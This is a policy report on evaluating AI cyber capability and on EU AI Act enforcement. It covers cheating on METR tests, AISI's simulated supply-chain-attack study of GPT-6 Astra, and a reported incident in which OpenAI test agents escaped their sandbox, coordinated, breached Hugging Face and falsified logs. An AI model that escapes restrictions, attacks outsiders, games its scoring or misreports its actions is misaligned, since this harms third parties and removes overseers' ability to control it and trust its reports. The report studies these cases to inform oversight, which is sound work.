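Once a model reaches the maximum score on a test, the test cannot measure how much better the next model is. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and a model with twice its ability would get the same score.

METR, which estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete, has a similar problem with its software tests. The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection were designed to take 16 hours or more. METR's estimates above that length therefore rest on very little evidence and could be too high or too low.

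A perfect score can still tell a regulator whether a model has passed a threshold, but it is much less useful for comparing models, which the Code of Practice requires for its "similarly safe or safer" exception. If the imaginary model Heron is the reference model and its successor also solves every task, the successor meets the condition that it score no higher than Heron, even if it is much better at hacking.

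Benchmarks on which models can still score higher can mislead too if they contain few tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task collection. A small benchmark that happened to include many of those tasks could make a stronger model look weaker. The AI Office should therefore check whether the reference model had already reached the maximum score and how many tasks the comparison used.

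Harder tests are the best remedy, but they take time to build. Meanwhile, testers can compare models on cost and speed. Both Astra models beat Zero Energy in every completed run, but the newer one cost less than half as much to run. Testers can also test models on real products, as Irregular does in FrontierCyber, where models are still far from the maximum score.

Old tests can also overstate a model's ability, because the answers may have been in its training data. In Astra's case, OpenAI's retest on newer flaws suggests that memorization alone does not explain the improvement.

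### When a model cheats

Testers have to decide how to count a success that the model achieved by breaking the rules. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. Sol often exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task did not allow. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and the estimate depended heavily on how it counted those attempts:

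| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Estimate beyond the test's reliable range |

These are software tasks rather than hacking tasks, but a cyber test could have the same problem. The imaginary company Birch sets its first cyber tier at tasks that take an expert 40 hours. With results like these, Birch's model would be below the tier under METR's usual method and above it under either alternative. Birch could choose the method that suited it and still report an accurate number.

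METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, so counting the cheating as success probably overstated its ability. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. METR said it had changed none of its conclusions, but warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

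Cheating should less clearly count as failure in a hacking test than in other tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI examined sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber tests, including Sol in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. By AISI's definition, a model cheats when it pursues the goal of a task by doing something that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task's scope. A model that gets its answer by breaking into the testing software has demonstrated a hacking ability, even though it has not completed the assigned task. If the tester records only a failure, the regulator never learns about that ability.

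A tester can publish the score with and without the disputed runs and let officials read the records of what the model did. AISI points out that models with similar pass rates can differ in safety, for instance because one is more likely to disrupt systems or misreport its progress. The records can also expose ordinary mistakes in the test. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI corrected the model's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test.

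### Further training after release

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can continue training it, so the developer's last test may understate what the model will later be able to do. The size of this error is uncertain for hacking. The closest evidence comes from biology, where AISI studied open-weight protein-design models and found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data was an effective safeguard but did not necessarily withstand fine-tuning. Models may behave differently for hacking, especially since code has so many other uses that a developer could not filter most of it out.

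Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals or teach it new skills. Testers can prepare for the removal of refusals by measuring the model without them. If Heron were an open-weight model, Alder should assume that users could get it to solve at least the 23 tasks it solved after thorough elicitation, even if the published version solved only 14.

New skills that attackers train into a model are harder to anticipate, because the result depends on the attackers' training data and computing power. Alder could fine-tune Heron for hacking before release, using resources similar to those of the attackers in its scenarios. This is the best available method, but it gives an estimate rather than an upper limit, because another group may later get better results.

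### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Even if testers avoided all these errors and measured a model's hacking ability perfectly, they would not know whether the model would attack something nobody had asked it to attack. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this question, done at AISI before Astra's public release. The study was partly a response to an earlier AISI test in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

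The researchers had a language model write 100 scenarios. In each, the model under test had to solve a difficult hacking challenge against a specified target, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model actually had no connection to any outside system, and other language models simulated the results of its actions. The researchers switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are supposed to block such attacks, and ran each scenario five times.

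AISI counted how often each model attempted a full supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that other people use. The instructions did not ask for this or suggest it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs reached their limit before the model had finished, so the rates could have been higher with more time.

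The result depends little on the ten scenarios in which Astra had gone out of bounds most often in early tests, though using them might seem unfair to it. Astra attempted an attack in 26 of 50 runs on those scenarios, and even if the main figure includes them, leaving them out would lower its rate only to about 27%.

Next, the researchers added one sentence to the instructions for the ten scenarios, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Attacks on outsiders fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (8%), although Astra was just as good at hacking as before. With so few runs, the true rate after the change could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, so the sentence helped but was not a reliable safeguard.

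Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of the runs on these ten scenarios. The same automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A company that leaves an agent working overnight with automatic replies could create the same misunderstanding. Part of the danger would then come from the company's setup, which a test of the model's hacking ability would not cover.

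Models sometimes detect a test and may then behave differently. Souly and colleagues consider this the main limitation of their study. Astra mentioned signs of a simulation more often than the older models did, which may explain part of the increase. The researchers still found its behaviour concerning because it sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

OpenAI's own tests ranked Astra and Sol in the opposite order from AISI's. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely to take unauthorised or destructive actions while browsing or doing office work. These results do not necessarily contradict AISI's, because the same model can stay within its limits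 in one situation and exceed them in another. But a regulator who saw only one set of tests would reach the wrong conclusion about the situations covered by the other.

A low rate of attacks can also reflect a lack of skill rather than restraint. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI's follow-up study, found that most of the models it tested sometimes attempted such attacks, Claude Mythos 5 most often. When models did not go through with an attack, some reasoned that it would be harmful or out of scope, while others cited practical obstacles. If a model stops only because it cannot get any further, its successor may succeed. The reasons models give are not always reliable, but testers should at least check whether restraint or lack of skill led to a harmless result.

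### Can a safety margin absorb the errors?

Supporters of capability tests can reply that a result is a lower bound on a model's ability. A model that takes over a simulated network can do at least that much under those conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have lacked the ability, needed more tokens, or failed by chance.

Suppose half of all new models have a dangerous hacking ability, and a test detects it in 70% of the models that have it but wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. A model that tests positive then has a 93% chance of having the ability (0.35 ÷ 0.375), while one that tests negative still has a 24% chance (0.15 ÷ 0.625). If better elicitation raised the detection rate to 95%, the chance after a negative result would fall to 5%.

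Positive results can also be wrong, for example because the setup was faulty or the training data contained the answers. However, testers can check the record of a successful run for these problems. They cannot tell from the record of a failed run what the model would have done with ten times the budget. The lower-bound defence is therefore sound when a regulator wants to justify stronger safeguards, but it gives little support to a developer that wants to show its model is harmless.

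The Code's safety margin is meant to help with that second case. It works for errors whose size is roughly known. Alder's margin of 15 percentage points, for instance, could allow for a small sample. But in AISI's example, a larger token budget adds 25 points, so the same margin would be too small for a test with too few tokens.

The sevenfold gap between two hours and 14 hours in AISI's measurements is even harder to cover. It corresponds to about 13 months of progress if task length doubles every 4.7 months. To cover it with the margin alone, Alder would have to apply the safeguards meant for eight-hour tasks to any model that measured about 70 minutes or more. This would restrict many models that pose little danger, and it would inconvenience the defenders who use them. Alder would do better to repeat the test with 50 million tokens and keep the margin for errors it cannot measure, such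 as improvements that users will make after release.

Adding a safety margin to a threshold for hacking ability cannot account for how likely a model is to use that ability. Astra attacked outsiders in 52% of runs in one case and 8% in another, but its ability was the same in both, so a stricter capability threshold would have treated them alike.

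## What happened when models under test attacked real systems, and could the EU act?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. Nine days after OpenAI admitted this, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Both companies briefed the European Commission, which later sent them binding questions. By early December the Commission had not announced a model evaluation, an order or a fine over the incidents. It may lack the power to punish everything that happened, because the AI Act excludes most testing of a model before it goes on the market.

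### The attack on Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI ran it with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. Two of the models, the commercial product GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of similar size, took part in the attack. The internal model, which OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage.

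Each agent was a copy of a model working on one task. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but from 8 July some of them got around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

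According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July and took full control of at least one machine. They went from access to a single server to administrator-level access in under 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data, and obtained login details for other company systems. Some private data ended up in public datasets. The agents also edited private source code, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products.

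The agents also broke into an application that a customer ran on the cloud platform Modal, though Modal said its own platform remained secure. They stored material in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or products.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI later said Astra was not involved. That is true of the model OpenAI released in September, but some of the agents that gained administrator access inside OpenAI on 19 July ran on an unreleased model from the same family.

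Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) adds that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen login details. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

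OpenAI stopped the test and began shutting down the internal model and related models. It reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving them, then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI took nine days from the discovery to find every running version of models it knew to be dangerous.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

The agents had been getting around OpenAI's restrictions since May. During training that month, one left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and others began leaving notes of their own. An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.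 The agents got online again the next day.

Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI largely accepts this. It says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how much the agents were communicating, and that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read models' written reasoning, and it used them on much of its training, but it had not switched them on for these tests. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is for the August version of the system, which may have been better than the July version. Even so, the missing monitors are a more worrying failure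 than the unknown software flaws the agents exploited, because OpenAI could have fixed the monitoring gap with tools it already had.

### What the agents were after

The independent investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Early reports, including one by Fortune (2026), had said the agents were looking for the test's answers. Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible to solve. Within hours, some had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they had read that the scoring system would also check how an agent had obtained its answer.

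OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores. OpenAI's figures support the investigators' account of the impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

Some agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was unauthorised. One held back until another agent posted a go-ahead, much as Astra treated automatic replies as approval in AISI's simulated tests. Others refused to take part. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A lack of malice would not rule out a fine under the AI Act, since the Commission can also fine a provider for negligence. The missed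 warnings would be better evidence of negligence than anything the agents wrote.

METR's investigation provides the best outside evidence about the attack, but OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, focused on the week from 7 to 13 July, and did not check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR said it had noted any removal important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

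The investigators had about 1,300 very long records of what agents did and wrote, and left much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the records evaluated. The falsifications were small, but they mean that a regulator cannot assume that a test's logs are accurate.

### Other tests that went wrong

The Indian Express reported that Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. It also reported that the tests dated back to April and had been set up wrongly. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

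Public testers, including AISI, had the same trouble. In one of AISI's own tests, its agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Dubach notes that OpenAI said incidents involving AISI and Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face attack. These cases suggest that the problem is not confined to companies rushing to sell a product.

*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also lists Meta among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after agents probed US government websites. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) mentions access to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, among OpenAI's incidents.

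### A faulty test or a risky model?

If testers leave an internet connection open by mistake, they can correct this without changing the model. The breaches at Anthropic began with mistakes in setting up the tests. Those mistakes explain how Claude could reach three real organisations, but not why it attacked them. If Claude thought they were part of the exercise, clearer instructions might prevent a repeat. If it recognised them as real and carried on, it might do the same while working for a customer.

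OpenAI's test had faults, including the impossible tasks and the missing monitors, but a configuration error cannot explain the whole attack because the agents got around the restrictions. OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that the training had rewarded some of it. That habit probably carried over to the test.

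After the attack, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model compromises the surrounding computer systems while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This is encouraging for ordinary users, but even a low rate can cause harm at scale. Suppose a model without those protections compromised surrounding systems in 20% of runs. A hundredfold reduction would lower the rate to 0.2%, but a company running 10,000 agents could still expect about 20 of them to do so.

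### What the scores had predicted

The attack showed that OpenAI's models could break into real systems, and that ability should not have surprised anyone. OpenAI had treated an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity since February, and it ran ExploitGym because it expected its newer models to be capable.

A score on ExploitGym could not have shown that the agents would target Hugging Face, and it could even have been falsely reassuring. The 198 tasks that no model had solved would have counted as evidence of limited ability, but the agents stuck on those tasks caused most of the trouble.

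The scores also came from tests in which each agent was supposed to work alone. METR found that the agents together achieved things that none could have achieved alone, partly because some risked their own results by running experiments to inform the others. OpenAI had trained the internal model to collaborate. A regulator would have needed to test many copies together to learn what a thousand could do.

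Evidence about how models tend to behave had given better warning. In June, METR had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated frequently, and OpenAI's records showed agents breaking out of their restrictions during training. But neither indicated that an attack on this scale was coming. One of the three investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack had come as a surprise, and called it "a major warning shot". OpenAI did not build its test of how often models compromise infrastructure until after the attack.

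### Does the AI Act cover testing?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they go on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and excluded work must still comply with other EU law. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the exclusion puts the companies' tests beyond the Act's reach.

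The wording gives them a good argument, since running ExploitGym on an unreleased model is plainly testing. Article 3(63) also supports them, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The exclusion also has a practical reason, because if the Commission could fine a company for every test that went wrong, the company might run fewer tests or choose ones it expected its models to pass.

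OpenAI's test does not fit the Act's definition of testing in real-world conditions, even though the agents acted on the live internet. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI was running a laboratory test, and attacking Hugging Face was not the agents' intended purpose. A court might read the exception more broadly, since outsiders need protection whether or not a company meant to expose them to a model, but it would have to go beyond the wording of the definition.

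The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. Recital 114 calls for appropriate measures throughout the model's lifecycle. Under Recital 115, providers should report a serious incident caused by a model's development or use. The Code of Practice also requires signatories to assess a model while it is still in training. It would be odd for the Act to list development as a source of risk but not cover anything that happens during it.

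The companies could answer that recitals cannot override an article and that the Code is voluntary. They could also accept part of the lifecycle argument and say that a company selling a model in the EU has to show that it dealt with the risks from the model's development, but that the Act does not regulate each test.

This reading gives effect to both articles, so it seems the most defensible. The Commission could not fine OpenAI for the attack as such, but it could ask why the company's risk assessment had not foreseen that models under test might attack outsiders, and whether OpenAI had addressed that risk before it sold the next model. People familiar with the Commission's thinking made a similar point in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the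 exemption.

### Models on sale and models nobody can buy

The Act's exclusion for testing before release ends when a model goes on the market, so the Commission needs to know which model did what, and when. GPT-5.6 Sol is the easier case. If OpenAI was already selling it in the EU when the tests began, the exclusion no longer applied. OpenAI could object that the agents ran without the usual safeguards, in a form no customer could buy. That objection is weak because the Act's duties apply to the model, and switching off the filters around a model does not obviously create a new one.

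Agents running on Sol executed code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data into a public dataset. That would give the Commission something to investigate, although these agents played the smaller part in the attack. Dates also matter for Anthropic, because the Commission would find it harder to pursue a breach that happened before Mythos 5 reached its first customers in June, and Anthropic's tests went back to April.

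The internal research model is the hardest case. OpenAI never put it on the EU market, and only a small number of its staff used it. Under Recital 97, the duties for model providers should not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes, does not need it to supply a product or service to others, and does not affect people's rights with it. But the recital also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission could rely on that sentence, but it would be using a recital to cover a model that the articles appear to leave out.

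As a result, the AI Act is probably weakest against the model that did most of the damage. A company could keep its most dangerous model in-house for years, use it for research, and have to explain little to the AI Office until it sold something built on the model. National laws against hacking still apply whether or not a model is on the market, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI does not depend on Article 2(8). But both mostly deal with harm after it has happened, whereas the Act is supposed to make companies assess the risk first.

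The Future of Life Institute explains that the duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Hugging Face attack took place between those dates, so a company could also argue that the Commission may not fine it for conduct that predates the enforcement powers. The Commission could try to avoid this argument by relying on shortcomings that continued after 2 August 2026, such as an inadequate risk assessment for a model still on sale.

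### What the Commission has done

On 31 July, Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before going public and would send more information. One official left open whether the Commission would follow up formally, The Indian Express reported.

A briefing does not necessarily count as an incident report under the Act. The European Commission requires providers to report serious incidents through a secure platform, EU SEND. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, so its first report would have been due by 25 July under the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology policy, later confirmed that both companies had reported incidents. Her confirmation does not establish whether every report arrived on time or whether the companies reported every incident.

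The first binding requests for information followed in August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Borak reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had already received requests, so some must have gone out earlier. One set went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data, and covered those summaries and copyright.

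The copyright requests had nothing to do with hacking. The security requests were related to the incidents because, according to Constantin, one subject was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. But these requests covered the companies' general practices, and Virkkunen did not describe them as questions about particular attacks.

Virkkunen spoke about them twice in October. On 9 October she addressed the scientific panel, which the European Commission had called to a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and on how well people can monitor new models. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests. She also suggested that companies' warnings about their own products might be partly marketing, but said a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to AWP.

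On 14 October in Dublin, she said that the AI Office had started to enforce the rules, but did not name any company. Euronews reported the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily provided documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, so it had sent both companies requests about the two summer incidents. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, said it had not verified this. Euronews may have been describing the August requests, which went to the same companies and covered related subjects.

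The clearest evidence comes from Virkkunen, who told journalists in Lisbon in November that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents the previous Friday, 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had answered the earlier requests and the AI Office was still analysing the replies. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, dates the questions about the incidents to October. Virkkunen's date is more reliable because she spoke on the record and distinguished the two rounds of questions.

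In its November questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also wanted information about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies, and not only these two, sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The Hugging Face attack supports her claim, since the victim discovered it first, and a duty to report incidents can work only if the company notices them.

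| Step in 2026 | About the incidents? | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings by OpenAI and Anthropic, by 31 July | Yes | The Commission left formal action open |
| Requests on security, evaluation and monitoring, August | Indirectly | Companies replied |
| Requests on training data and copyright, August | No | No penalty announced |
| Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, 6 November | Yes | Commission assessing the replies in early December |

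The Commission has not announced any use of its stronger powers over the incidents. IAPP reported that in the spring, when Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions use Mythos Preview, a Commission spokesperson told reporters the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed" once its powers began. An evaluation could help the Commission establish whether a model still tends to attack outsiders, but the Commission would need the companies' records to reconstruct what happened in July.

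The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, which work on AI policy and safety, signed an open letter with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies report. The letter claims that AI systems attacked European IT systems, but in November the Commission was still trying to establish whether this had happened.

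In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision might slip to January. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. If it opens proceedings, the companies will probably rely on Article 2(8), and the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide how much testing the article protects.

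## What evidence would regulators need besides capability tests?

A capability test measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. To judge the danger, a regulator also needs to know how many people would misuse the model, how often its safeguards would stop them, how much damage a successful attack does and how quickly defenders repair their software. Developers hold much of this evidence, and nobody collects some of the rest. Researchers have begun to combine the available figures into estimates of harm, but these are still too uncertain for a regulator to use to set a precise threshold.

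### From ability to harm

Regulators can estimate the harm a model adds by multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes, the added chance of success and the loss per success. In an invented example, 1,000 criminals each make ten attempts a year to break into a company, and every success costs the victim €200,000. Without AI, 2% of the 10,000 attempts succeed, and the damage is €40 million. With a model's help, 5% succeed and the damage is €100 million, so the model adds €60 million in damage.

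The developer then introduces safeguards that keep the criminals from using the model in 90% of attempts. Only 1,000 attempts now have the higher success rate, so the added loss falls to €6 million, although the model's capability score is unchanged.

Harm can also rise while the score stays the same, because more people may take up crime and no hacking test can predict how many. If easier attacks attracted another 500 criminals and the model had no safeguards, there would be 15,000 attempts and 750 successes. The damage would reach €150 million, including €110 million added by the model.

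An expected loss can hide the worst cases. A 1% chance of a single €6 billion attack has an expected loss of €60 million, but a country can absorb 300 break-ins that together cost €60 million more easily than one €6 billion disaster. Estimates for disasters are also harder to check against experience. According to GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, a catastrophic attack on the US power grid would have to black out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

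### Published estimates

The most detailed attempt at this calculation is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. The paper models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each, it estimates the same four factors as in the invented example, with and without AI.

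One study divided each attack into steps from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue and multiplied the chances of completing them, since an attacker has to complete them all. An AI model therefore adds most risk when it helps with the step the attacker is least likely to complete. If an attacker has a 90% chance at each of four steps and a 30% chance at the fifth, the whole attack succeeds about 20% of the time. Raising the chance at the fifth step to 60% doubles the overall chance to 39%, while raising one of the other steps to 100% increases it only to 22%.

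The researchers connected test scores with these factors by asking cybersecurity experts what would change if a model could solve particular tasks from two public benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Each expert gave a best guess, a plausible range and a confidence level, then revised these estimates after discussing them with the others. A computer simulation combined the ranges into a distribution of annual losses.

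Nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached took part, and they assessed only ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts. In the ransomware case, the human experts expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large.

In the models, the AI of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases and lowered it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute the decreases partly to the simulated experts, which predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers but also gave ranges that were too narrow. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The estimates assume that attackers have full access to the model, so they leave out the effect of safeguards.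 They also leave out defenders' responses. Cybench, one of the inputs, is already too easy to measure further progress, since Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task that Anthropic gave it.

Regulators also need a baseline to estimate any increase in damage. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates worldwide damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate scales up surveys of British businesses and American individuals and adds spending on security. It includes online fraud but excludes stolen intellectual property, so it only loosely matches the Code's definition of cyber offence.

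From that baseline, AI would add $1 billion in damage a year if it raised cybercrime by 0.2%. The researchers concluded that the data are too incomplete to detect such increases directly.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) used the same baseline to compare ways of releasing a model as capable as Mythos Preview. Its central estimate was that letting the public use the model freely through the developer's service would add $67.9 billion in damage a year. Nearly three quarters of this came from common crimes such as phishing. Defenders also use AI against these crimes, but the calculation did not account for it. To keep the added damage below $1 billion a year, restrictions would have to reduce misuse to about 1.5% of its level under public access (1 ÷ 67.9).

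The researchers chose many of the inputs themselves and describe them as illustrative. The target would be about 7.4% with a baseline of $100 billion and about 0.7% with a baseline of $1 trillion. The only conclusion they consider firm is that unrestricted public access would add more than $1 billion in damage whichever baseline is right. Their central estimates also put public access with strong safeguards above the acceptable range, although Anthropic and OpenAI have both sold their strongest models this way. The lack of an obvious jump in cybercrime would not prove the researchers wrong, since $67.9 billion is only about 14% of a very uncertain total.

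### Who holds the missing figures

Different kinds of evidence help with different parts of the calculation:

| Evidence | What it helps to estimate | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Added chance of success | Developers and test institutes |
| Safeguard tests | Share of attackers who get the model's help | Developers and outside testers |
| Propensity tests | Attacks that nobody asked for | Developers and test institutes |
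| Misuse and incident data | Attackers, attempts and losses | Developers, victims, police and insurers |
| Security audits | Chance of a stolen model or an escape from a test | Developers and their auditors |
| Patching records | Chance that a known flaw still works | Software makers and users |

### Safeguard tests

Regulators could easily misread safeguard test results, because testers often measure the share of requests blocked, while the harm calculation uses the share of attacks in which the model helps. If a filter blocks 90% of dangerous requests, an attacker who makes ten independent requests has a 65% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In the invented example, the added loss would then be about €39 million instead of €6 million.

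Developers normally combine several safeguards, so a regulator needs to know whether the same attack can defeat more than one of them. Suppose identity checks, a filter and account monitoring each stop 80% of attackers. If the safeguards fail independently, 0.8% get past all three (0.2³), which would meet the 1.5% target. If every trick that defeats the filter also defeats the monitoring, 4% get through (0.2²). OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex had a weakness of this kind, because its account reviews relied on the monitor that the testers' jailbreaks had evaded.

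Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would have to measure, including how often identity checks accept false applicants, how often users evade monitoring, how often criminals take over approved accounts, and whether criminals can get access through someone else. Developers have the best data on all of this, and some of it may not be public. Even a good result becomes outdated when attackers find a new method, so the AI Office should ask how much time and skill each successful bypass took and have testers repeat the tests after release.

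### Propensity tests

When a model attacks without being told to, the harm depends on how many tasks people give it and how often it attacks while doing them, not on the number of criminals. If customers gave it ten million tasks a month and it attacked an outsider in one of every 100,000, there would be 100 attacks a month.

Testers would need about 300,000 runs without an attack to rule out a rate of one attack per 100,000 runs with 95% confidence. That is far more than AISI's study of GPT-6 Astra could provide with its 100 scenarios. Small tests can reveal common bad behaviour and show which instructions reduce it, but evidence of rare behaviour must come from the developer's records of real use. Testers also read models' written reasoning to learn why the models acted as they did, but this evidence may become less useful as new models become harder to monitor.

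### Misuse and incident data

Data from real attacks avoid the artificial conditions of a test, but developers and victims each see only part of what happened. A developer can see that someone asked its model for malware but may never learn whether the attack worked. It also can't see what a criminal does after switching to an open-weight model. A hospital knows what damage an attack did but usually cannot tell whether the attacker used AI.

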